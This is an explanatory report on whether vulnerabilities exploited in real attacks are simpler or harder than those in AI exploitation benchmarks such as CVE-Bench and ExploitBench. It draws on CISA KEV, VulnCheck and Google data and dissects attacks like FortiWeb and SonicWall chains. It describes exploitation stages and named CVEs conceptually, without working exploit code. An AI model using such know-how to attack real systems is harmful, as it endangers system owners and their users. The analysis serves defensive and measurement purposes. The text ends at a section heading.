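# Are the vulnerabilities attackers exploit easier or harder than those in AI benchmarks?

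## What makes a vulnerability easy or hard to exploit

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running code on a company's server. Exploiting it means using the mistake in this way. Since 2024 researchers have tested how well AI agents (language models that can run tools and react to the results) do this, often by rebuilding publicly recorded vulnerabilities in containers, which are sealed-off copies of a program and its surroundings. A collection of such tasks is a benchmark, and the share of tasks the agent solves is its score. Daniel Kang, who built the web-application benchmark *CVE-Bench* (2025) with Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, questioned such scores in a talk about it. An agent from his laboratory could find and exploit up to 60% of fifteen randomly chosen vulnerabilities,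 but he asked whether AI could really find 60% of exploits in the wild.

Some people who have compared benchmark tasks with the flaws attackers use think the tasks are too easy to be informative, though others disagree. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) examined the fifteen vulnerabilities in an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and found public exploits for eleven of them, all "very simple". He saw little evidence that agents could discover or exploit anything complex or novel. Later results count against that conclusion. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model without a general release, managed to run code of its own choosing on 18 of 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. But Rohlf's criticism of the tasks still holds. If serious attackers rely on exploit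 chains, which use several vulnerabilities in sequence because no single one gives the access they want, then success on flaws that take a few lines of public code to exploit shows little about what such attackers could do with AI.

Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that attackers take the easiest route to their goals, and that most reach them through phishing, stolen passwords and vulnerabilities that are already public. Jiwon Lim's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the think tank CSIS, similarly judges that most attacks by AI-enabled adversaries relied on existing methods. Neither writer discusses benchmarks, but if they are right about attackers, a benchmark task built on a simple public flaw resembles much of what attackers exploit, and its easiness is a strength.

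Some benchmarks may also be harder than the typical real case. The V8 tasks run on default release builds with every deployed defence enabled, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these bugs against the deployed version. But browsers accounted for less than 10% of the exploited zero-days that Google counted in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*), so an agent could fail nearly every V8 task and still carry out many of the attacks that happen.

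### The vocabulary

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CVE is the publicly numbered record of one such vulnerability in one product or component. What counts as one vulnerability is partly convention. Under the rules, those who assign the numbers should consider whether a vendor could fix two problems independently, and should treat interdependent conditions, such as a buffer overflow that happens only when an integer overflow does, as a single vulnerability.

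A CWE is a standard category for the kind of mistake behind a vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-8088, a vulnerability in the archive program WinRAR, falls under "path traversal". The CVSS base score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker can reach it and what damage it allows. One of its fields, attack complexity, records whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The score doesn't measure the skill or time needed to write an exploit, so two vulnerabilities with the same score can differ by months in the work they require.

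"Zero-day" has two meanings that are easily confused. Charrier and colleagues use it for a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was public. In a benchmark, it usually means that the agent is not told what the flaw is, even if the vendor patched it years ago. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public. Benchmark builders often call the matching setting "one-day" and give the agent a description of the flaw. *CVE-Bench* has both settings. An agent that solves a benchmark's "zero-day" task has rediscovered a flaw, which is impressive, but its exploit may not work on an up-to-date system.

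### Five kinds of mistake

Command injection happens when a program includes a user's text in an instruction to the operating system without keeping the two separate, so the operating system runs some of that text as a command. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists an example, CVE-2025-54948, in its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The flaw affects the management console of Trend Micro's Apex One security product.

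Path traversal comes from similar carelessness with file names. A program is supposed to stay inside one folder but accepts a file name that leads out of it, so an attacker can read or write files elsewhere.

Missing authentication is even simpler. Developers leave a sensitive function, such as one that changes administrator settings, open to people who haven't logged in. Sometimes they require a login on the main route to the function but overlook a second route. CISA lists a similar mistake in the file-transfer server CrushFTP (CVE-2025-54309), where faulty validation on an alternate channel let remote attackers obtain administrator access.

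Programs convert their internal objects into a stream of data to store or send them, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from that data. It is unsafe when a program rebuilds whatever it is sent, because an attacker can send objects whose reconstruction triggers further actions, which can include running code. Microsoft's SharePoint Server had such a flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-53770.

Memory corruption occurs mostly in software written in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer must track how large each block of memory is and whether it is still in use. If the programmer makes a mistake, the program may write input past the end of a block (an out-of-bounds write) or keep using a block it has already freed (a use-after-free). Either error can let an attacker replace data the program relies on.

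Charrier and colleagues observe that injection and deserialization flaws often give reliable remote code execution "without the complexity of memory corruption exploits". In command injection, the attacker uses a feature that already works, because the program was going to run a command anyway. Exploiting memory corruption means making the program malfunction and then controlling the malfunction so that it does something useful to the attacker.

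### Where the difficulty lies

"Hard to exploit" can refer to the difficulty of at least five tasks: finding the flaw, triggering it, using it to gain useful control, reaching a vulnerable target, and doing all this reliably.

Finding a vulnerability can take far more work than exploiting it once it is known. In the GPT-4 experiment that Rohlf reviewed, the agent exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities when it had the CVE description and 7% when it did not. Part of that gap may come from web search, since a description also makes it easy to look up a public exploit, and Rohlf suspected the agent of doing this. More recently, a newsletter from the software company Pixee (2026) described a chain of flaws in the web-publishing system WordPress that an AI model found in July 2026. The security firm Searchlight estimated that a human researcher would have needed weeks to months to find the chain,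 while another firm, watchTowr, reproduced one of the CVEs within minutes of disclosure. Searchlight's estimate is a guess reported secondhand by a vendor, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but an error in the estimate would hardly explain a gap between minutes and weeks.

Triggering a vulnerability means getting input to the faulty code in a way that causes the fault. A command injection may need only a single request. The difficulty of triggering memory corruption varies a good deal, even within one program. Lee and Brumley gave agents the patch for each V8 bug, which shows where the mistake was, and publicly available models reached the patched code on nearly every bug. They produced crashes most often on type confusions in WebAssembly (a compact code format that browsers run). They rarely produced crashes on bugs in the just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into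 machine code while a page is running, because those faults depend on how and when the compiler optimises code.

Most of the extra work in exploiting memory corruption comes between causing a crash and gaining control of the program. Lee and Brumley divide this work into 16 capabilities. Roughly, the attacker first turns the bug into a reliable way to read and change data inside the V8 engine's own memory area. They then escape the V8 heap sandbox, which confines damage to that area, and find where things are in the rest of memory, whose layout the operating system randomises to make locations hard to guess. Only then can they redirect the program to code of their choice. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers only this work, in 898 tasks. Its agents start with an input that already triggers the bug and must develop it into unauthorised code execution in ordinary programs,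 V8 or the Linux kernel. Turning on standard defences substantially reduced the agents' success but did not eliminate it. Command injection requires almost none of this work, because triggering the flaw already runs the attacker's command.

An attacker also needs a target that has the flaw and is open to attack, which benchmarks usually supply. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that in capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles where the solver recovers a hidden string, the host is identified in advance and known to be vulnerable. In a real engagement, the attacker must find the vulnerable machines among harmless ones. A target may also have a vulnerable component installed without being exploitable. In the benchmark *VEX-Bench* (2026), the agent receives a project and a known CVE in an outside library the project uses, and must work out whether the CVE affects the project.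 Configuration matters too. The CrushFTP flaw, for example, exists only where the administrator does not use a particular proxy feature.

People forget that an exploit also has to be reliable. In an earlier essay, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), Rohlf explained why failed attempts matter less with web flaws. A web application that receives a malformed request returns an error and keeps running, so an attacker can try hundreds of variations. Ordinary tools automated this long before language models. A failed attempt on a program written in C may crash it, which can end the attack and alert the owner. ExploitGym makes such crashes less of a setback by letting agents reset the target to a clean state.

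The WinRAR path traversal flaw from 2025 was easy to exploit in some ways and hard in others. It is a simple type of flaw, and according to CISA, a malicious archive could let an attacker execute arbitrary code. The attacker doesn't have to work out a memory layout, but does have to get the archive to someone who will open it with a vulnerable version on Windows. Somebody also had to find the flaw, which was obscure enough to have remained unpatched. Once it was known, it was easy enough for several groups to use. Charrier and colleagues report that UNC2165, a criminal group they had never before seen use a zero-day to get into a network, was exploiting it by mid-July 2025, and that other groups were doing so in the same period.

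CVE-2025-48543 is a use-after-free in the Android Runtime, the system that runs Android apps. The reward is large because a successful exploit executes code inside a service with system-level privileges. Access is difficult for a different reason than with WinRAR, since the exploit that Charrier and colleagues describe starts from a Chrome process that the attacker has already compromised with another exploit. The attacker then has to manipulate memory to exploit the use-after-free. However, the flaw may have been easier to find than it looks, because attackers had earlier used related, publicly known flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox along the same path, which would have given an expert some idea where to look.

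### Which real attacks to compare with

Suppose that in one year a spyware company uses a chain of three memory-corruption flaws against 20 people, while criminals use one command-injection flaw against 10,000 servers. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Memory corruption would account for three quarters of the vulnerabilities exploited that year but only 0.2% of the attacks. A benchmark consisting entirely of command injections would therefore look badly skewed if we counted vulnerabilities, but almost perfectly representative if we counted attacks.

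Analysts usually count exploited vulnerabilities rather than attacks, because those data exist. CISA's catalogue has one entry per exploited flaw, with a field for known use in ransomware campaigns but no tally of attacks. An Excel flaw from 2007 that CISA added in August 2025 therefore counts the same as the SharePoint flaw added a few weeks before. Exploit chains also inflate this kind of count. Charrier and colleagues give chains of three or more vulnerabilities as one reason why their total for mobile devices rose in 2025. The results also depend on which vulnerabilities are included. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, operating-system command injection ranks ninth among all recorded flaws but first among exploited ones.

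Counting attacks gives more weight to exploits that are easy to repeat. Pixee reports that watchTowr's honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) logged tens of thousands of exploitation attempts after the WordPress disclosure. A catalogue would record the same episode as a handful of CVEs at most. However, attempts are easier to count than break-ins, and an automated scanner that tries every system can inflate the count while breaking into few of them.

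Harm is what most people care about, but it is the hardest thing to add up. There is no agreed way to compare an extortion campaign against Oracle's customers, stolen source code and spyware on a phone, all of which appear in Google's review of 2025. A columnist in Washington Technology (2026) relays the claim that the majority of the most consequential recent incidents involved credential abuse, social engineering or supply-chain compromise rather than zero-days. If that is right, exploit chains account for a smaller share of the damage than their reputation suggests, but it doesn't show how much harm attackers did with known, simple vulnerabilities. The CSIS commentary reports that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, but this also doesn't show how many attacks needed no exploit, because an intruder can exploit a vulnerability and then work without malware.

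Much of the original dispute comes from the choice of measure. Saxe writes about what most attackers do, which is close to counting attacks. Someone worried about a few well-equipped groups is weighting attacks by actual or potential harm, and can accept everything Saxe writes about the majority and still be worried.

All three measures also depend on what defenders detect. MITRE warns that some exploitation is hard to detect, including attacks that partly take place outside the victim's network. Charrier and colleagues think their count for edge devices (the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers between an organisation and the internet) is probably too low, because most of these devices cannot run the usual monitoring software. They also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits. The missing cases therefore include both simple flaws and very difficult ones, in unknown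 proportions.

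## Which flaws appear in catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities

Nobody has a complete record of the vulnerabilities attackers use. The closest substitute is a catalogue to which an organisation adds a CVE once it has evidence that someone exploited it. CISA KEV, kept by the US agency CISA, held 1,484 entries after the 2025 additions, according to SecurityWeek (2026). The security company VulnCheck's catalogue, VulnCheck KEV, grows faster. Google keeps its own count, which is smaller than either. All three can help show whether exploited flaws are mostly simple, but the answer depends partly on each organisation's rules about what to include.

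### How a vulnerability gets into a catalogue

CISA started its catalogue in November 2021, after repeated incidents in which public bodies had failed to patch well-known flaws. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, CISA's former section chief for the catalogue, gives four conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number. Users must be able to do something about it, usually by installing a patch. CISA must have observed exploitation itself or learned of it through a channel it trusts, so published exploit code is not enough. The flaw must also matter to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments.

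Each condition keeps some exploited flaws out. A Windows flaw known as BlackLotus (CVE-2022-21894) was still missing when Beardsley wrote, because it had no straightforward fix that CISA could order agencies to apply. CISA also has reason to be cautious, because each entry obliges more than 100 federal agencies to act, and Beardsley calls every listed flaw "a million-dollar bug". SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA's KEV with this form* (2026) quotes an older blog post by Beardsley and two CISA colleagues about the "detective work" of confirming a case, which includes telling real exploitation from mere scanning for vulnerable machines.

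VulnCheck's rules are looser. It doesn't require a patch or other remedy, and it has no duty to focus on products the US government uses. It found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue (Gale, 2026, *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*). Gale works for a security vendor, but SecurityWeek gives the same figure for CISA.

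### The kinds of mistake in CISA KEV

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CWE list, analysed 182 CISA KEV records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the mistakes behind them by both frequency and severity, so cross-site scripting, with seven records, comes last, below two categories with six each. The final column below shows each category's rank in MITRE's 2025 Top 25, which is based on all recorded vulnerabilities, exploited or not.

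| Kind of mistake | Exploited CVEs | Rank a year earlier | Rank among all recorded flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Use-after-free | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 11 | 7 | 21 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Code injection | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by an alternate path | 6 | 14 | outside the Top 25 |
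| Heap-based buffer overflow | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 21 | 1 |

Code injection resembles command injection, but the program treats the attacker's text as part of its own code. A heap-based buffer overflow is an out-of-bounds write in the memory a program requests while it runs. In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's script to other visitors, whose browsers then run it.

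The counts add up to 104, the same total as in MITRE's own breakdown of the list. Memory corruption, which covers use-after-free, out-of-bounds writes and heap overflows, accounts for 32 of the 104 (14 + 12 + 6), or 31%. The three injection categories (operating-system commands, code and cross-site scripting) account for slightly more, at 34. Missing authentication and alternate-path bypasses together account for 17.

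The 31% is a share of the 104 mappings in the top ten, each of which links a record to one of ten categories. MITRE examined 182 records, and the others belong to less common categories or have no usable label. If each mapping belongs to a different record, there are 78 others, and some of those may be memory corruption too. The 32 known cases make up 18% of the 182 records, which is close to a minimum for memory corruption's share of the whole set.

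Most CISA KEV entries are almost certainly not memory corruption. For memory corruption to reach half of the 182 records, it would have to account for 59 of the 78 outside MITRE's top ten, which is hard to believe given what else the catalogue contains. Beardsley lists the last twelve flaws that CISA added in 2025, after MITRE's period had ended. Three are labelled as memory corruption. The others include an unrestricted file upload, a hard-coded cryptographic key and a failure to verify a signature properly, none of which falls into MITRE's top ten.

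When people call exploited flaws simple, most have in mind command injection, code injection, missing authentication, path traversal and alternate-path bypasses. Together these categories have 54 of the 104 mappings, or 52%. Adding deserialization and cross-site scripting brings the share to 69%. Simple flaws therefore clearly outnumber the others in the top ten if deserialization counts as simple, but have only a bare majority if it doesn't.

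MITRE's comparison of exploited flaws with all recorded flaws is also evidence against the idea that attackers just pick whatever is easiest. Cross-site scripting is the top category overall but only tenth among exploited flaws. SQL injection, which slips an attacker's text into a database query, is second overall and absent from the exploited top ten. Neither is usually hard to exploit. All three memory-corruption categories rank higher among exploited flaws than they do overall, whereas they should rank lower if ease were all that mattered. MITRE suggests several possible reasons for the differences, including how easy a flaw is to exploit and whether it gives attackers an effect they want, such as running code.

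These rankings rest on small numbers, though. Use-after-free rose from ninth to second in one year with only 14 records in the latest list, and cross-site scripting rose from 21st to tenth with only 7. The previous list drew on 144 records, according to MITRE's analysis for that year. A cluster of exploited flaws in one vendor's products could move a category several places.

### CISA's own review

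In August 2026, CISA published a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), the review concluded that most compromises in that period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed, known vulnerabilities, rather than from nation-state zero-days or advanced methods.

This is good evidence that most attacks are unsophisticated, but it concerns compromises rather than individual flaws, so it doesn't settle what share of the exploited flaws are simple. Known vulnerabilities also aren't necessarily simple. A criminal with a ready-made exploit for a known memory-corruption flaw may need little skill, but somebody else has already done the difficult work.

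According to Help Net Security, the review also found that 41.5% of CISA KEV entries map to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses", which have appeared in its Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, gives the same percentage but says that these weaknesses were once described as "unforgivable". MITRE's 2007 definition of an unforgivable vulnerability includes a trivial exploit, so if Lagonsin were right, the figure would directly measure the share of exploited flaws that are simple.

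He has probably merged two findings. Gale and Help Net Security both say that the 41.5% refers to stubborn weaknesses and, separately, that three of today's ten most common CWEs would have counted as unforgivable. A stubborn weakness is just one that developers keep introducing. Memory corruption persists too, partly because removing it can mean rewriting large programs in another language, so the 41.5% can include very difficult flaws.

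In its announcement of the review, CISA says that many attackers exploit simple, known flaws, and also that improper input validation and memory-safety vulnerabilities are the most reliable entry points. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a bulletin from an association of US credit-union supervisors, reproduces the announcement.

Gale's account of the review and MITRE's top ten differ on which mistakes matter most. Gale lists six that CISA identifies as the main drivers of compromise, and none is a memory-safety category. The six include SQL injection and improper input validation, the most frequent weakness in the catalogue, but neither is in MITRE's list. The lists cover different periods, which may explain some of the difference. Labelling may also explain some of it, because MITRE recommends specific categories wherever possible, and "improper input validation" can describe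 many mistakes that also have a more precise name.

### Counts by technology and by attacker

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 additions in the first half of 2026. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, account for one-third of them, a larger share than VulnCheck has seen before. Attackers also kept exploiting edge devices from many manufacturers, including Cisco, Fortinet and D-Link.

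Content management systems account for a large share of the entries, which suggests that simple flaws are common. Many of these entries concern plugins (small add-ons) for WordPress. Plugins are normally written in PHP, which manages memory for the programmer, so their flaws are rarely memory corruption. They are more likely to be mistakes such as missing login checks and injections. However, VulnCheck groups the entries by product, which doesn't establish how difficult any particular flaw is.

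However, the number of plugin flaws in the catalogue also depends on who assigns CVEs. VulnCheck links the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to rapid growth in plugin entries, which came after the WordPress security firms Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan decided to assign CVEs to far more plugin flaws. Patchstack and Wordfence were also the first to report exploitation for 90 of the 495 entries. Attackers may well have used plugin flaws just as heavily before, when fewer of them had CVEs. The one-third share therefore reflects diligent record-keeping as well as attackers' preferences. A product whose makers rarely request CVEs would look safer than it is.

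Google counts far fewer exploited vulnerabilities than VulnCheck. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, while VulnCheck added more than 80. Google also appears to track a different mix of attacks. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives an average of 11 zero-days a month for 2026, which would be about 60% of Google's total. In VulnCheck's catalogue, only 23% of the new entries had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE appeared.

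Google counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. A much larger share of the flaws on Google's list were exploited before a fix existed. Somebody had to find those flaws without a public description, so Google's list should look harder overall than VulnCheck's, even if writing the exploits took the same effort.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 14% of the flaws Google saw exploited in 2026 were in edge and security appliances, and that Google rated over 65% of those as high or critical risk.

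Google also reports that the number of exploited flaws it rates "High Risk" rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The rating is Google's own and measures how dangerous a flaw is. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server with one request is dangerous partly because it is easy to exploit, so a rise in high-risk flaws doesn't mean that attackers are doing more difficult work. The counts are also small enough to vary widely from month to month. Zero-days reached 22 in August alone, twice the year's monthly average. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that vendors' disclosure schedules and bursts of attacker activity can easily sway monthly counts.

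Google and VulnCheck both find that attackers exploit very few disclosed vulnerabilities. Google puts the share at 0.23% of this year's disclosures. VulnCheck gets 1.4% by dividing the number of new entries in its catalogue by the number of CVEs published in the same period, though some of those entries concern CVEs more than four years old. On either figure, a benchmark of forty CVEs drawn at random from this year's disclosures would contain, on average, fewer than one that attackers had used. A random sample of CVEs can be a reasonable test of general ability, but it represents real attacks poorly.

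### Why severity fields and labels don't settle the question

The CVSS attack complexity field does not reliably identify the simple flaws. Beardsley gives the full CVSS ratings for the last twelve additions of 2025, and ten have low attack complexity. Those ten include a use-after-free in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, and an out-of-bounds memory access in Google's Chromium. The two with high complexity are a missing authorization check in a SonicWall appliance and a hard-coded key in file-sharing software from Gladinet.

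The hard-coded key is rated more complex than the browser flaws, though it probably takes no more skill to exploit, because the complexity field describes outside conditions rather than skill. A browser exploit can take months to write and then work every time. Twelve entries are too few to estimate the share of "low complexity" entries in the whole catalogue, but they show that even a very high share would not prove that exploited flaws are simple.

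Beardsley uses other CVSS fields to measure how directly an attacker can use a flaw. He counts flaws that an attacker can reach over a network, without logging in or needing a victim to do anything, and that have a high impact on system integrity. Of the 1,488 entries in CISA KEV in mid-January 2026, 483 (32%) qualified. The rest require something more, such as an account, a foothold on the machine or a person who opens a file, or have less impact on integrity.

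Most entries in CISA KEV are not simple if "simple" means that a stranger on the internet can take control with that single flaw. But many of the entries that fail this filter may still be technically easy. One of the twelve, a missing authorization check in a Digiever video recorder, fails because the attacker needs an ordinary account. Another, a MongoDB flaw, requires no login but fails because it exposes data without letting the attacker change it. Conversely, an out-of-bounds write in WatchGuard's Firebox firewall passes the filter despite being memory corruption.

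An entry for ASUS Live Update also passes, although it isn't a typical programming mistake. CISA lists it as embedded malicious code, meaning that someone put harmful code into the product. A CVSS score for the resulting vulnerability doesn't measure how hard it was to insert that code.

Ordinary additions to the catalogue are just as mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* (2026) describes a batch that CISA added on 26 August 2026, including a deserialization flaw in a web library, an out-of-bounds write in the Linux kernel and a new memory overflow in Citrix's NetScaler, an edge device. The batch also includes a race condition from 2015, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. Race conditions can be awkward to exploit, but this one has the lowest severity score of the six, 5.1, so choosing benchmark tasks by severity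 would probably exclude it.

CWE labels can also describe the mistake itself poorly. CISA lists a 2025 Chromium flaw under "improper input validation", which might suggest a careless mistake in a web form, but the flaw could allow an attacker to escape the browser's sandbox. Its entry for a 2013 Internet Explorer flaw describes memory corruption but uses a general CWE for resource management errors. An analyst who sorted these entries by CWE alone would miss the sandbox escape and the memory corruption.

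Missing labels are common too. In August 2025, four of the twenty newest entries in CISA KEV had no CWE. Two were flaws in N-able's N-central, software for managing other computers, though their descriptions name deserialization and command injection. The other two were the 2007 Excel flaw and an "unspecified" vulnerability in D-Link cameras. MITRE works from the CVE records, which may be better labelled, but it warns that some descriptions give too little detail for anyone to identify the mistake. It also notes that analysts sometimes label a heap overflow with the broader category of out-of-bounds write. That error would change the ranking of the two categories but not the 31%, because both count as memory corruption.

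Flaws with the same CWE can differ widely in difficulty, even when the label is correct. An out-of-bounds write in an old program with few defences may be far easier to turn into control of the program than one in a modern browser. Exploiting a deserialization flaw can take one request with a public tool or a long search for objects that do something useful when the program rebuilds them. Memory corruption is harder to exploit on average, for the reasons given earlier, so the labels are informative about large groups of flaws but a weak guide to any single one.

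### What the catalogues miss

VulnCheck's decoys, which are real hosts running vulnerable software, provide the most direct check on CISA KEV. In the first half of 2026, the company saw attackers exploit 61 of its 495 newly listed flaws on these hosts. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA KEV.

Some of the missing 49 may fall outside CISA's remit, and CISA may add others later. But not all of them are trivial. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into systems, collect credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. CISA had listed neither flaw when VulnCheck published its report.

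Catalogues can also list a flaw months after attackers start exploiting it. SC Media's *CISA adds Oracle WebLogic bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in Oracle's web server software that an attacker can exploit easily and without logging in. CISA added it on 24 August 2026. The head of the security company Hadrian told SC Media that another firm, CloudSEK, had seen exploitation as soon as public exploit code appeared in January, followed by high-volume automated attacks on its decoy. An analysis of CISA KEV in July would have missed this flaw, even though attackers had been using it on a large scale for months.

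Decoys are also biased, because they catch people who attack whatever they can find on the internet. They won't record an exploit that a government sends to one journalist's phone. VulnCheck's additional evidence is therefore much more likely to add simple, widely used flaws than difficult ones used against carefully chosen targets.

Simple exploits can also go unnoticed. MITRE says attacks on login and permission checks can be hard to detect because monitoring tools may need training on the particular application. A general-purpose filter may not distinguish someone who has bypassed a login page from someone who has logged in. Detection also depends on people being willing to report what they find. Beardsley says some vendors share details quickly because they want customers to patch, while others hold back when disclosure might damage their reputation.

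Counts of difficult exploits can change long after the attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day figures for 2025 may shift as investigators discover past incidents. Comparing catalogues suggests that CISA KEV contains too few simple, mass-exploited flaws. But comparisons can't reveal exploits that everyone has missed, so the true share of memory corruption could still be higher than in the catalogues.

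## What dissected attacks show, from single flaws to exploit chains

A catalogue entry records that someone exploited a flaw, but not which part of the attack took effort. Researchers can often work that out by recovering the exploit and taking it apart. They have done this for only a few attacks, so these cases can't establish how common each kind of attack is. But they do test whether labels such as "zero-day" and "memory corruption" reliably indicate difficulty.

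### Google's 90 zero-days

In Google's review of 2025, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days and gave technical accounts of several attacks. The count was up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Enterprise technology, the software and appliances that organisations run, accounted for 43 of the zero-days (48%). Both the number and the share were the highest Google had recorded. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products. The other 47 were in end-user products, including 39 in operating systems for computers and phones. Browsers accounted for under 10% of all 90.

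About 35% of the zero-days (31 or 32 flaws) were memory corruption, only slightly above its 31% share of MITRE's top ten for CISA KEV, even though zero-days are where one would most expect advanced work. Google gives no figures for the other categories, so we can't tell how many flaws were as simple as a command injection. But its review describes missing input validation and incomplete authorisation checks as common in security and networking products, and calls SQL and command injection in web-facing appliances "rudimentary avenues for initial access".

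Google observes that injection and deserialization flaws often give reliable code execution without the complexity of memory corruption, which is especially important for zero-days. Someone who discovers a new use-after-free in a phone must still turn the flaw into control and keep the exploit working across models and versions. A command injection in a firewall needs little further work, and a request that works on one appliance will usually work on others with the same software. Such appliances also tend to have high privileges and connections into the rest of the network, so the attacker may not need a second flaw.

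The 35% may overstate how often attackers rely on memory corruption. Google counted 15 zero-days in mobile devices in 2025, up from 9 the year before, partly because researchers recovered more complete exploit chains. In earlier years they sometimes found only part of a chain. If most flaws in phone chains are memory corruption, finding more of each chain raises that category's share even when the number of attacks stays the same.

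### Where the work went in six attacks

The table compares six attacks on the five parts of difficulty described earlier: finding the flaw, triggering it, gaining useful control, reaching a vulnerable target and doing all this reliably. The last column is a judgement based on the published analyses, since nobody has measured the effort directly.

| Attack | Vulnerabilities used | Memory corruption | Hardest part |
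|---|---|---|---|
| FortiWeb firewall, 2025 | One | No | Finding the flaw |
| SonicWall SMA 1000 gateway, 2025 | Three | No | Finding the flaws, and reaching an appliance without old patches |
| Samsung image files, 2024–25 | One known | Yes | Gaining control, though less hard than usual |
| Chrome to the Linux kernel, 2025 | Three | Yes | Gaining control several times, reliably |
| FORCEDENTRY on iPhones, 2021 | Several | In the first stage | Gaining control |
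| Operation Triangulation on iPhones, analysed in 2023 | Four zero-days | Yes | Finding an undocumented hardware feature |

### One flaw in a firewall, three in a gateway

FortiWeb is a Fortinet product that organisations place in front of their websites to filter out attacks. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in its management console, CVE-2025-64446, to create administrator accounts for themselves. Fortinet classifies the flaw as path traversal. Greenbone's *CVE-2025-64446* argues that it is also an authentication bypass, because the attacker's request reaches an old component that doesn't check logins properly. The flaw is easy to exploit. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU118555 Path traversal in FortiWeb* (2025) rates its attack complexity as low, with no account or action by a victim required.

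The hard part was finding the FortiWeb flaw, and someone did so well before the public knew about it. An alert from NHS England, part of the country's public health service, says the flaw was first exploited in July 2025, citing CERT Orange Cyberdefense, a security company's response team. Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, traces the first public sign to 6 October, when the firm Defused posted about an unknown exploit for Fortinet devices. Researchers then noticed that some FortiWeb releases already seemed to contain a fix that Fortinet hadn't announced. Fortinet didn't publish an advisory until 14 November, after watchTowr had published its analysis.

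From then on the attack took almost no skill. The security company Rapid7 pointed to a ready-made module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, and warned that broad exploitation would probably follow within days. An attacker still needed a vulnerable console reachable from the internet, but many people kept looking for one. The vulnerability database GCVE shows 41 connections to decoys on one day in September 2026, ten months after the advisory.

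Whether CVE-2025-64446 counts as a zero-day at a given moment depends on when the unannounced fix came out, but the exploit was equally easy before and after. "Zero-day" describes how much warning defenders had, so a zero-day can be easy enough for a beginner to use.

An exploit that Google collected in late 2025 chains three flaws in SonicWall's SMA 1000, a gateway that gives employees remote access to a company network. According to Charrier and colleagues, it first obtains an administrator's session through a weakness in how the appliance creates login tokens. SonicWall had patched this weakness in January 2025. The exploit then uses a deserialization flaw to run commands with limited privileges, relying on a common public tool for much of this step. Finally, it gains full control of the appliance through CVE-2025-40602, the only zero-day of the three, which was in an internal service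 that ran files without checking whether they had a valid signature.

None of the three flaws involves memory corruption, and each would look modest on its own. The zero-day is the least useful alone, because a remote attacker can't reach the internal service without first getting a foothold on the appliance. The hard part was finding the flaws and seeing how they fit together, which takes close knowledge of one product but hardly any of the exploit engineering that memory corruption requires.

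The attacker also needed a suitable target. SonicWall had fixed the deserialization flaw in March 2024, so the chain Google observed should have worked only on appliances more than a year and a half behind on updates. Appliances with that fix still had the zero-day, but the attacker would have needed another way in. Google's list of 90 therefore includes a flaw from an attack that depended mostly on customers who hadn't installed old patches.

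### A shallow flaw in Samsung phones

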